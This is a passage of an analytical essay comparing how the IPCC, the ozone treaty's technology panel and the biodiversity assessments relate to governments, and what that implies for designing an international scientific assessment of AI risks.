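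Supporters of the proposed schedule have answers to most of these objections. The co-chairs let the review periods overlap so that experts could compare the drafts. The IPCC's rules call for coordinating its sessions with related international meetings as far as possible. Luxembourg argued that the proposed schedule was no more rushed than the fifth assessment's, and that the sixth had taken longer because of the pandemic. Bill Hare, who heads the research and advocacy group Climate Analytics, says that a majority of countries want the reports in time, including the least developed countries and small island states. If so, the governments asking for delay cannot speak for developing countries as a whole. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees clear obstruction by some countries but thinks some of the comments about inclusion are legitimate.

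By autumn 2026 the quarrel had spread to the budget, since each timetable required different meetings in 2027 and governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one. Without a budget, the IPCC's secretariat could not have paid for author meetings after December. Governments met again online at the start of December and agreed on part of a budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026). More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to. This complaint was well founded, whatever the motives behind some of the demands for delay.

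The online session put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC said in its press release that the outcome allowed work on all planned reports to continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading". Skea had said in April that publishing everything before the stocktake ended would require a decision by the end of 2026. Governments have now missed that date, so at least one report will probably come too late, although they have not formally abandoned the faster options.

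Researchers disagree about how much a late report would matter. Climate Analytics (2025) considers the sixth assessment vital to the first stocktake's call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Hare recalls that IPCC authors attended the stocktake's workshops and contradicted governments that made weak arguments. They would have no basis for doing so if their report were unpublished. The second stocktake began collecting information in November 2026 and finishes its technical phase in June 2028. Even the fastest options would deliver only the physical science by then. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the convention's secretariat, thinks reports published in 2028 would put countries under more pressure but would not change the interests that decide the outcome. Governments could also turn to the UN Environment Programme's annual reports or the International Energy Agency's figures,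 though they have not approved either line by line.

### Whether the IPCC can be neutral

The disputes described so far were about governments interfering with the science, but some scholars complain that the science steers policy while being presented as neutral. Mahony traces this argument through a chart that authors and reviewers call the "burning embers". It first appeared in the 2001 assessment, and its bars change colour to show how different kinds of risk grow as temperatures rise. The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and the authors wanted the chart to help policymakers judge for themselves where danger begins.

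A US government reviewer replied that merely suggesting there was enough evidence for such a judgement came close to prescribing policy. Others thought the chart put the danger too far off. During the chapter's revision for the next assessment, an American reviewer found it so normative that it verged on the "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C target. In 2014 the UK proposed removing dotted lines from the version in the summary so that it would "appear scientifically neutral". These governments disagreed about what the same rule required for much the same chart.

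The more recent criticism concerns scenarios, in which computer models calculate how the world could meet a temperature target, usually at the lowest cost. Many scenarios in the 2014 report relied on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a technique known as BECCS that nobody had used at close to the necessary scale. Critics such as the policy researcher Oliver Geden and the climate scientist Kevin Anderson accused modellers of telling politicians that their targets were still achievable when emissions had barely begun to fall. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen, whose work Mahony discusses, call the IPCC a "corridor-maker". They argue that the IPCC narrows the routes governments consider, though it does not tell them which to take, and that policies the economic models cannot represent are overlooked.

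Bolivia made a similar complaint in Berlin. Its delegate asked how far the scenarios had considered only market-based approaches, and the authors answered that the models used too many different methods to be sorted that way. They had some 900 mitigation scenarios and said they were offering information for evaluating options, not judging their feasibility. After talks with Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, they added that the models had limitations and that developments outside the range were possible.

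Edenhofer has given the fullest reply from inside the IPCC. He compares scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators, who choose the route. *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), published by PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where he worked, quotes him as saying that facts and values are entangled and that the authors had tried to be explicit about their assumptions. With the philosopher Martin Kowarsch, he argues that an assessment can remain non-prescriptive if it explores several routes, reflects different values and sets out the consequences of each route. His version of neutrality therefore allows authors to make value judgements, provided they disclose them and leave the choice of route to policymakers.

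Disclosure answers part of the criticism, since a minister who knows that a scenario depends on an untested technology can reject it. But the minister still can't choose a policy that no scenario includes. Even 900 scenarios offer little reassurance if most of the models share an assumption, such as continued economic growth, and Mahony notes that modellers have only begun to explore scenarios without continued growth. However, it is hard to show that the IPCC's scenarios caused governments to adopt BECCS. It has appeared in more national plans since 2015, but any government looking for a way to offset its last emissions might have arrived at it independently.

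An assessment can also steer policy by leaving out contested estimates, even if doing so looks neutral, because a planner who never sees the worst case will probably build a lower sea wall. The 2007 assessment excluded some of the highest projections of sea-level rise because they were so uncertain, and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that people who govern coastal cities would want to know about them. A later study of several IPCC projections, by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, argued that the IPCC's structures and processes for producing knowledge make its reports tend to "err on the side of least drama".

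### Proposals to bring the two bodies closer

Bodin and Gustafsson draw a different lesson from the IPCC's troubles. In a *Nature Climate Change* Comment, they call for a new approach to how the IPCC and the convention interact. The separation was partly meant to protect science from politics, and they say it has gone largely unchallenged since, causing the two bodies to miss many opportunities to work together. As evidence, they cite the only two occasions when they consider the bodies to have been truly aligned: the first assessment, which the IPCC finished in two years and which prepared the way for the convention, and the 1.5°C report.

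That undercounts the successes of the present arrangement, which include the land-use report of 2000 and the methods countries use to count their emissions. The two examples also support different conclusions. The IPCC produced the first assessment while it was still advising on a treaty, and it was the policy group's work that suffered. The 1.5°C report came from two separate bodies, one of which put a clear question to the other. That report is a good argument for making more such requests, and making them early enough, but it doesn't show that the separation itself was the obstacle.

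Dubash and his co-authors want scientists and policymakers to talk more, and sooner, about how to present sensitive material. Victor doubts that this would have helped in Berlin. Reviewers had sent in some 38,000 comments on the drafts, and almost none hinted at the fight over country groups that broke out in the final week. Earlier talks would help only if governments had not seen the problem coming, and they may instead have preferred to raise it when they had a veto.

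Stavins's experience is the main argument against closer ties between the IPCC and the treaty negotiations. The delegates who cut his section were already treaty negotiators, and closer ties would give negotiators more opportunities to protect their interests unless the new arrangements kept them away from the text. He wanted the IPCC to direct public attention to the technical summary and the chapters, which governments review but do not rewrite. Charles Kolstad, a Stanford economist who also worked on the report, agreed that the public should distinguish more clearly between the documents governments rewrite and those they only review, but thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process.

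Closer ties would not obviously end the deadlock over the timetable either. In 2023, the parties to the convention already invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the second stocktake, which is what Bodin and Gustafsson want. Both bodies have largely the same member governments and normally decide by consensus. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia says the countries resisting the faster timetable resemble those that have slowed or blocked talks on cutting emissions under the convention. These countries could block a closer partnership in the same way.

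## Ozone and biodiversity: an assessment tied to its treaty and one governments had not requested

Bodin and Gustafsson want the climate panel and the climate convention to work more closely together. The parties to the ozone treaty have worked closely with experts since 1989, convening their own panels, putting questions to them and using the answers when they revise the treaty's limits. On biodiversity, scientists at first worked with little involvement from governments. They wrote a global assessment between 1993 and 1995, but it had little visible effect on the negotiations.

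The ozone layer is recovering and biodiversity is still declining, but the two problems differed in much more than the organisation of their experts. The contrast therefore does not prove Oweke's claim, in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that "complete isolation from governments can render scientific findings irrelevant".

### Article 6 and the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most importantly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. Article 6, quoted in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, requires the parties to assess these limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene expert panels and decide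 on their membership and terms of reference. The panels then have a year to report. The climate convention had no comparable routine until the Paris Agreement's stocktake, and its parties still have to wait for the IPCC to settle its own timetable.

There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel draws on hundreds of scientists and reports on the ozone layer and the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the harm to health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines whether industry and farmers can manage without a given chemical, and what that would cost them. It has about 20 members and five standing committees of roughly the same size, on subjects such as refrigeration, fire suppression and the fumigant methyl bromide. The parties want about half the members to come from developing countries.

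TEAP's question is closer to policy than the science panel's. Governments can still argue about what to do after receiving an estimate of ozone loss, but they lose their main excuse for delay if TEAP finds that hospitals can already buy inhalers without CFCs.

### What the technology panel may recommend

TEAP's current terms of reference date from 2012. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, TEAP gives recommendations only "when specifically requested", and it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It may not judge the merit or success of any country's plans or regulations. The parties put questions to TEAP through decisions at their annual meeting. TEAP passes each question to a committee or sets up a temporary task force, usually for no more than a year. It also sends the parties a progress report every year.

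Its recommendations matter most when a country wants an exemption. A government that believes some of its growers still need methyl bromide after the phase-out must submit a nomination by 24 January. The methyl bromide committee publishes a first recommendation, normally in May, and a working group of the parties discusses it in June or July. The government can answer the committee's doubts or send more data. The committee then makes a final recommendation, and the parties decide at the end of the year.

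TEAP can do this without prescribing policy because the parties have already made most of the value judgements. They have defined a "critical" use as one where losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and the user has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The committee only has to say whether each case fits. People can still disagree about how much disruption is significant or what a farmer can afford. But a government that dislikes the committee's finding has to argue about its own growers' circumstances, because it has already accepted the definition.

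TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus among the experts, without government approval of the text, and must reflect minority views. They admit no observers to their meetings, and only people they designate may see the drafts. TEAP can add comments to a committee's finished report but can change it only to make corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. The ozone treaty's experts therefore have more control over their wording than IPCC authors have over a Summary for Policymakers, even though the IPCC is formally separate from the climate convention.

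### Experts with a stake in the answer

The parties have much more say over who the experts are. Individual governments nominate TEAP's members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. They also cannot be current representatives of a party, a rule that would have excluded the treaty negotiators who cut the IPCC's text in Berlin.

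The rule does not exclude people who work for industry. Engineers who build compressors are likely to know best whether a new refrigerant will work in one, and many of them work for companies that would gain or lose from the answer. The terms of reference deal with this mainly through disclosure. Every year members must declare potential conflicts of interest, which do not include strong opinions, and say who pays for their participation. The interests they must declare include patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, whether their own or those of a partner or dependant, and advising a government on its positions for the treaty's meetings.

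Members may withhold some information, for example to protect a trade secret, but they must say that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. In other cases, the member and the co-chairs first try to resolve the matter through discussion, with advice from a small body of officers elected by the parties. If that fails, TEAP can bar the member from an area of work by a three-quarters majority of the other members, so on a panel of 20, five colleagues could prevent it. A barred member may still answer questions if the panel asks.

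These rules show how a treaty can use industry's knowledge and limit the risk of bias, but they can't explain the treaty's early success. The parties adopted them in 2012, long after making their most important decisions about CFCs.

### From a halving to a ban

The 1987 Protocol required developed countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. The parties set up four panels for the first review, with technology and economics still separate. The science panel reported in 1989 that the agreed cut was far too small. The atmosphere contained about three parts per billion of chlorine, which would at least double during the next century even if every country complied. To return Antarctic ozone to near its natural level, countries would have to stop all emissions of CFCs, halons (used in fire extinguishers) and the industrial chemicals carbon tetrachloride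 and methyl chloroform. The technology panel judged that industry could stop nearly all use of the controlled CFCs by 2000.

Under the science panel's terms of reference, published by the Ozone Secretariat, a working group of the parties, rather than the panels, had to combine the four reports and draft recommendations. The parties were to receive the combined report at least eight months before their second meeting. A paper for the first review, also from the Ozone Secretariat, gave delegates a simple measure of the danger: losing 1% of the ozone layer might cause 3% more non-melanoma skin cancer.

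At their second meeting, in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, and to end their use by 2000. They also agreed to phase out carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005. The panels published another assessment in 1991. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end of CFC use forward to January 1996, with a 75% cut by 1994. Developing countries had longer to comply.

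In May 1989, before any of the panels had reported, governments meeting in Helsinki declared that they would phase out CFCs by 2000 at the latest. The panels therefore cannot have been the source of that date, though their findings made it harder to abandon. Their influence on the other chemicals is clearer. The Helsinki declaration set no deadline for carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform, but the parties set one for each after the science panel had named them.

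The Protocol also made it easy to act on the findings. When a chemical is already on the treaty's list, the parties can tighten its schedule by a vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limit binds all of them without ratification. Adding a chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Parties to the climate convention cannot tighten a country's limits by vote.

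### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity at the Rio summit in 1992. A science body made up of government representatives advises the convention's parties, but in 1993 nobody had assessed the research for them. UNEP began the Global Biodiversity Assessment in May of that year, seven months before the convention came into force. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects, paid the $3.3 million cost.

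Scientists ran almost all of the Global Biodiversity Assessment (GBA). Hrabanski and Pesche (2015), in *From the GBA to the IPBES*, studied its archives and interviewed people who had worked on biodiversity assessments. They found that it had 13 scientific teams and 26 scientific coordinators, while only a few people from international organisations and campaign groups served as advisers or steering group members. The organisers consulted governments occasionally, and only at the review stage. About 300 experts contributed, mostly from rich countries. Ten of the 13 chapters dealt with biology, and the other three covered economics, conservation management and the effects of human activity, so most of the book would have been irrelevant to a minister looking for help with a decision.

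Accounts conflict on how governments received the assessment. Hrabanski and Pesche write that government representatives received it poorly, and that it was left out of the convention's process because it was independent science without a political mandate. But a consultant's evaluation from February 1996 says "the publication was well received", as quoted in Edberg (2014), *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, a later check of that evaluation for the GEF. The convention's science body had accepted a draft at its first meeting, in Paris, and UNEP launched the assessment at the conference of the parties in Jakarta in November 1995. The evaluator expected the science body to use it as its common reference.

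The evaluator wrote only three months after the launch, so this was a prediction. Edberg rated the ten-page evaluation moderately unsatisfactory, partly because it claimed that countries were already using the assessment without saying which ones or how. At the Jakarta meeting, the parties also called for a periodic report of their own, the Global Biodiversity Outlook, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 November 1995* (1995) records their decision to finance it through voluntary contributions. They may have wanted a report they could update regularly. But governments that regarded the new assessment as theirs would have had less reason to start another report at the meeting where it came out. Perhaps delegates were polite about the assessment in 1995 and then made little use of it, which would fit both accounts.

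The assessment's isolation from policy was partly deliberate. According to Edberg, it had no procedure for producing policy recommendations because of concern that they might pre-empt the convention's deliberations. The summary for policymakers still caused "substantial controversy" at a workshop in Panama. Avoiding recommendations had not made the assessment more useful to negotiators, and the evaluator thought that future assessments should have a way to develop recommendations.

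### How biodiversity got a plenary of states

The next attempt, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2001–2005, gave users a larger role. The GEF, foundations, the World Bank and others funded its $16 million cost. A board of 49 people acted as its policy authority, a separate panel supervised the science, and an executive office kept in touch with several environmental conventions. Some 1,360 experts took part. Its organisers had read the research on what makes assessments influential, and Hrabanski and Pesche found that internal design notes borrowed concepts directly from the Harvard project behind Clark and colleagues' book. The assessment was still independent, and no body of member states had to approve its findings.

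Governments then discussed a permanent body. In 2008, talks about following up the Millennium Assessment merged with a separate consultation on scientific advice for biodiversity. Three intergovernmental meetings followed between 2008 and 2010, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). At the first, governments asked UNEP to look for gaps in the existing arrangements, and at the second they considered possible functions and forms of governance. In 2012 states founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES).

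The IPBES plenary is made up of member states, which approve the summaries of its reports and accept the chapters, much as in the IPCC. A ten-person bureau supervises administration, and a panel of 25 experts nominated by countries oversees the scientific work. Unlike the IPCC, IPBES gave a prominent place to indigenous and local knowledge. At its second plenary, in Antalya in 2013, governments adopted a framework that covers both the services ecosystems provide and the idea of "Mother Earth", which indigenous representatives and several Latin American governments had supported. Hrabanski and Pesche see this openness as a response to pressure from groups that earlier assessments had left out, so the failure of 1995 was only one of the reasons for the new design.

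IPBES is less closely tied to its treaty than TEAP. *The IPCC Experience and Lessons for IPBES* (Compagnon and Cramer, 2016) places it outside the convention's negotiations, in the same position as the IPCC.

| Point of contact | Ozone technology panel | Global Biodiversity Assessment | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the questions | Parties, through decisions | Scientists, within a UNEP project | Member states, with requests from the convention |
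| Choosing the experts | Parties nominate and appoint panel members | Scientific organisers | Governments and other groups nominate authors |
| Approving the text | Experts only | Scientists, with a few government comments | States approve summaries and accept chapters |
| Recommending | Technical advice on request | No procedure for it | Options for action |
| Receiving the results | Parties' working group and annual meeting | Convention's science body and conference | Convention's science body, then its conference |

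Having a plenary of states has not guaranteed IPBES's reports a good reception. In December 2024 its members approved the summaries of two reports, one on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, and the other on the "transformative change" needed to stop biodiversity loss. The parties to the convention had welcomed IPBES's plans for both in 2022. When the convention's science body met in Panama City in October 2025, most parties wanted to welcome the finished reports too. Lim (2025), writing for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, reports that Argentina, Brazil and Russia, later joined by India, would agree only to "take note of" them. Delegates settled three of the ten paragraphs in their draft decision and left the rest to the next conference of the parties.

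The quarrel resembles the one in Katowice over the 1.5°C report. Nearly all the members of IPBES are also parties to the convention, so many of the same governments had dealt with the same reports twice in ten months. Argentina called the reports unbalanced and too policy-prescriptive. Brazil worried that some recommendations concerned matters outside the convention, and Russia wanted a wider range of authors. Approval in the plenary had not settled these concerns, several of which Lim thinks were valid.

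### Why ozone went better

One rival explanation for the difference is that CFCs were easier to regulate than the causes of biodiversity loss. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate, and those companies could hope to sell the replacements. In March 1988, a year before the treaty's panels existed, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. A panel organised by NASA had reported days earlier that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica. Biodiversity loss comes from farming, fishing, logging and building across the world, and no company can sell a replacement for a cleared forest. The IPBES report on transformative change traces the problem to causes such as the concentration of power and wealth, which delegates can't put on a phase-out schedule.

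Substitutes are harder to separate from the panels' work. Some were cheap, and a few electronics firms saved money when they stopped cleaning circuit boards with CFCs. But many replacements were still untested in 1987, and the prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop them. TEAP's committees then gave engineers from different firms and countries a place to compare what worked. The treaty and its panels therefore deserve some of the credit for cheap substitutes, along with lucky chemistry. Nobody can say how much, since the same companies might have found the alternatives without a panel.

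Ozone science was also easier to act on. Researchers could trace the damage from a known group of chemicals to a single layer of the atmosphere, and then to skin cancer, a risk that voters in rich countries understood. Chlorine in the atmosphere was a single measure of the whole problem. Biodiversity has no such measure, because a country can lose species, habitats and genetic variety at different rates, from different causes and at different scales.

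Money also helped. By 2014 the Protocol's Multilateral Fund had provided more than $3 billion to help developing countries comply, according to a UNEP meeting report. The speaker who gave this figure also praised the assessment panels, so even the treaty's supporters credit more than one cause. The Protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, which gave governments a reason to join whatever they thought of the science.

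It is also hard to credit closeness alone, because governments agreed to the first CFC limits in 1987, before the Article 6 panels existed. They relied on earlier work, including a large international assessment from 1986 that NASA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and others had sponsored. Its sponsors had ties to governments, but no treaty's parties had chosen its authors or set its questions. An assessment can evidently influence negotiators without being under their control. Compagnon and Cramer argue that even the IPCC, which has a plenary of states, has influenced policy mostly through the media and public pressure. They doubt that its reports shaped policy much outside the EU and a few countries such as Norway.

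The three biodiversity assessments make a better test than a comparison with ozone, because the subject stayed the same while governments became more involved. Recognition improved. The convention's science body now schedules time for IPBES reports, and a paper by the CBD Secretariat, the convention's staff, describes how the parties are asked for their views on what IPBES should assess next. Results for nature have been weaker. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that the convention's first global review, in October 2026, found countries off track to meet its 23 targets for 2030. IPBES also had more money than the 1995 assessment, more kinds of expertise and a better-established convention to report to, so its plenary may not be the only reason recognition improved.

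On this evidence, institutional design probably did little to make governments want to save the ozone layer, but it mattered more once they had decided to. The parties to the ozone treaty had a date for each review, experts who would answer the question they had asked, and a quick legal way to tighten a limit. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had none of these, and a plenary of states would not have supplied the legal mechanism. In 1995 the biodiversity convention set general duties for countries to carry out at home but no numerical limits, so even a government that accepted every finding had no agreed figure to change.

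## Proposals for AI: keep governments out, or bring them in

The ozone panels assessed the science for an existing treaty. AI has no global treaty with limits to tighten, so anyone designing an assessment of its risks has to guess what negotiators will need. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several designs. In one, governments would help write the report, and in another, an academic conference would carry out the assessment without them. The researchers disagree mainly about whether governments would do more harm by distorting the findings or by ignoring them.

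### The case for a buffer

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight jobs that international bodies might do and sorted them into two groups. The first, science and technology, included building consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, safety research, and developing and distributing AI systems. The second, rule-making and enforcement, included setting safety standards, helping states apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper proposed a Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" refers to the most advanced systems) to build consensus and a separate governance organisation to make rules. Its eleven authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report.

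Ho and colleagues begin their case for a commission with disagreement among experts, who are divided even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. They feared that such disagreements would get worse as AI's effects multiplied, making it harder for states to act together. Some dangers may also call for action before any harm has occurred, when there is no accident to persuade doubters. An account agreed by experts from many countries could give governments a common starting point.

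Ho and colleagues thought the commission would benefit from, and might need, "a clear buffer" between its experts and policymakers, because policymakers act on their own states' political and economic interests. They expected AI experts to be more exposed to political pressure than climate scientists because there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, whereas a recent IPCC report had 234 authors from 66 countries who drew on 14,000 papers. If states nominated the AI experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts would not have a similarly robust field of research to draw on.

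Ho and colleagues make this point in a footnote and do not explain how a discipline protects its members, but the mechanism is fairly clear. A climate scientist nominated for political reasons still has to write a chapter that thousands of colleagues can check against a large literature, so an eccentric conclusion would stand out. On AI, a government could nominate respected researchers who sincerely believe that humans will never lose control of AI systems, or others who think it could happen soon. Neither choice would look like interference, but either could do much to determine the findings.

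Ho and colleagues also doubted, given the state of the research, that a broadly representative commission could reach a consensus. Ideally, they wrote, its main decision-making bodies would represent all regions, and its working groups would consist mostly of scientists. But on a subject this uncertain and controversial, broad representation might make it harder to solve the scientific problems or to agree on anything meaningful. They suggested that AI's rapid progress might require more nimble advisory panels with less political authority. If legitimacy mattered most, a commission could instead copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

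Insulating experts from governments can keep a scientific consensus from being distorted but cannot create one. A thin literature also weakens the experts' authority, since a minister has less reason to defer to people reasoning from a few papers, whoever appointed them. The field's immaturity is therefore a reason both to insulate the experts and to expect that governments will not simply take their word. As a partial remedy, Ho and colleagues proposed that the commission build up the field itself by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES did for biodiversity.

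Researchers have published far more on AI risk since 2023, but the largest risks remain hard to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that modellers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but have no past AI catastrophe against which to check a model of one. Trials can test parts of a model, such as how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but not the whole path from a capability to a disaster. Some estimates also change greatly when modellers switch from one plausible assumption to another. So a government that dislikes an estimate can choose a different assumption, and modellers have no historical record with which to refute it.

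Workshop participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that would draw together independently built risk models, but they thought the IPCC's reliance on consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. Jackson and colleagues expect similar pressure on AI, because leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. They want a body that can resist this pressure and still have the legitimacy of broad participation, but they leave open how to build one. Pressure might also run the other way, since a country far behind in AI could welcome alarming findings that slowed the leaders.

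Keeping governments at a distance does not limit companies' influence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that an AI panel has to show that it is independent of both industry and states. They consider disclosure of interests insufficient and also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw. They propose pooled funding, so that no government pays for a particular output, and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat. Where experts disagree, they want the panel to publish the competing views and the basis for each.

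Separation from industry limits access to evidence on the most advanced systems, much of which companies hold. The ozone treaty's technology panel dealt with a similar problem by admitting company engineers and requiring them to declare their interests. Jackson and colleagues' participants preferred an intermediary outside both government and industry. Their model was NASA's confidential system for people in aviation to report safety incidents. That system was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

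The think tank Chatham House is more optimistic about what scientists can achieve. Its *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that exchanges led by scientists can depoliticise discussions of AI safety, because scientists work from evidence and are more comfortable than political leaders with uncertainty and scrutiny. It cites the IPCC as a "strong example", but governments run the IPCC, so the IPCC's record is poor evidence for leaving the work to scientists.

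### The case for giving governments a part

Research on the IPCC partly supports both sides. According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, states use the IPCC to negotiate a shared understanding of climate change, and each tries to shift that understanding to strengthen its position in the treaty talks. The approved report is both a summary of the science and a political agreement. Supporters of a buffer between scientists and governments can cite states' attempts to distort the science, while opponents can reply that experts cannot produce an agreement between states on their own.

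In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that the UN should produce that kind of agreement. The paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024, while states were negotiating over a UN panel. Its 24 authors do not all agree with every point. One of the main contributors, Robert Trager of Oxford, also worked on Ho and colleagues' paper, so the two sides of this debate overlap.

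Pouget and colleagues judge an assessment by whether governments accept it as a basis for acting together. They argue that scientific rigour alone does not achieve this, because governments also want to see their own perspectives represented. In a separate article, *Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, Pouget writes that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". Pouget and colleagues also value the consensus-building process itself, because officials who help to draft a report come to understand and accept its findings, and take that understanding into other negotiations and into domestic policymaking.

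The evidence is mixed on how often governments ignore assessments they had no part in. They made little visible use of the independent biodiversity assessment of 1995, but they agreed to limit CFCs after reading ozone research that no treaty's parties had commissioned. Pouget and colleagues themselves cite the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that influenced UN work without any formal link to it. The UK government had commissioned the review, so it was hardly isolated from politics, but other states had no part in drafting it. An outside report can evidently influence governments if it is good enough and well timed. The argument for involving governments is stronger as a claim that their involvement makes a report more likely to have influence, especially when its findings threaten powerful interests.

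Pouget and colleagues oppose a purely scientist-led process at the UN because they expect it to lose the advantages of both approaches and produce "a muddled outcome that falls short on all scores". The UN has to satisfy nearly every country, and they say many, including China, France and many poorer states, worry less about advanced AI than about missing its economic benefits. A UN report would therefore have to cover a wide range of subjects, leaving less room for the most dangerous systems and giving governments more to argue about. Keeping officials out of the drafting would not avoid this, because member states would already have negotiated the mandate. It would also give up the political acceptance that comes from governments taking part, which is the UN's main advantage over a group of academics.

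The prediction about scope is more convincing than the one about acceptance. UNSCEAR, the UN radiation committee, has kept its authority even though governments don't approve its reports. Governments supply data, request reports and review drafts, and the General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the results. Pouget and colleagues reply that radiation science is fairly stable and that UNSCEAR has a narrow mandate and few members. These differences are real, but they show only that the UNSCEAR model would be harder to use for AI. Pouget and colleagues also concede that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

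### One slow report and one fast one

Pouget and colleagues recommend two reports. The UN would produce one of them, a broad report on AI's risks and benefits, on a cycle of several years. Governments and scientists would work on the text together, as they do in the IPCC, and separate working groups would give every country something relevant to its concerns. They admit that this may be too ambitious, because later bodies modelled on the IPCC have not had the same influence and the IPCC itself has become more politicised.

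The other report would cover only risks from advanced AI, and a separate organisation would publish it at least once a year. It would build on the Safety Report, whose chair has final say over the text. An international group of independent academics would have editorial control. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little further influence. The report could include forecasts and scenarios. Pouget and colleagues think governments would easily politicise this material if they helped draft it, because the most uncertain claims, such as the likelihood of a future event, leave the most room for political interests.

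The organisation hosting the annual report would need expertise, independence, protection from political and commercial disputes, and participation from a broad range of countries, including at least the main AI powers. None of the candidates met all four. The network of government AI safety institutes was close to the technology but represented a small group of friendly, mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had long produced yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to become an equal partner there. The International Science Council, which brings together national and international scientific bodies, was independent and inclusive, but its funding was uncertain.

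Choosing the safety institutes could also undermine the separation of assessment from rule-making. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of these institutes would oversee audits of advanced AI models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. If the same network also hosted the scientific report, its staff would help judge how dangerous AI is in general and then use that judgement to stop particular projects. Developers and their governments would have reason to call the report biased. Jackson and colleagues' participants objected to a similar conflict of interest, saying that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it.

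Pouget and colleagues want the reports to be linked but independent. The UN could sign an agreement asking for the annual report as an input, and the two groups could share advisers or hold joint events. But the experts should not have to wait for the UN before publishing, and neither group should press the other to reach matching findings. The UN should also draw on other sources, so that countries with no part in the expert report do not feel that someone else has written the conclusions for them.

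This plan gives governments ownership of one text and experts control of the other, but the two texts may cover different AI systems. Even with a cycle half as long as the IPCC's, governments would be approving conclusions about models that companies had long since replaced. Officials would still gain knowledge and contacts, but a negotiator who needed to know what current systems could do would have to use the expert report, which governments had not approved.

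### A council that can amend the report

Trager also co-wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a response to an early UN draft resolution. It proposed a single UN body that would publish a report every year and give governments a say over the text. The body would have a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry, supported by four working groups. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the list of experts and the final report.

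The experts would write the report, and their wording would stand unless the council changed it. Any council member could add a footnote recording its dissent. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to reservations, which let a state join a treaty while objecting to a particular paragraph. Amending the text would require at least a two-thirds vote of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted. The council would aim to approve the whole report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues chose voting because a yearly report leaves no time to seek consensus as the IPCC does.

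This would prevent one government, or a handful, from holding up a report or removing a finding, which Agrawala had also wanted to prevent at the IPCC. However, the plan gives experts less protection against a large coalition. IPCC authors can reject a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but under this plan 27 states could overrule the experts without showing that the evidence supports the change. Fourteen states could also deny the whole report the two-thirds majority it needs for approval, and they might use that threat to obtain a change they could not win as an amendment.

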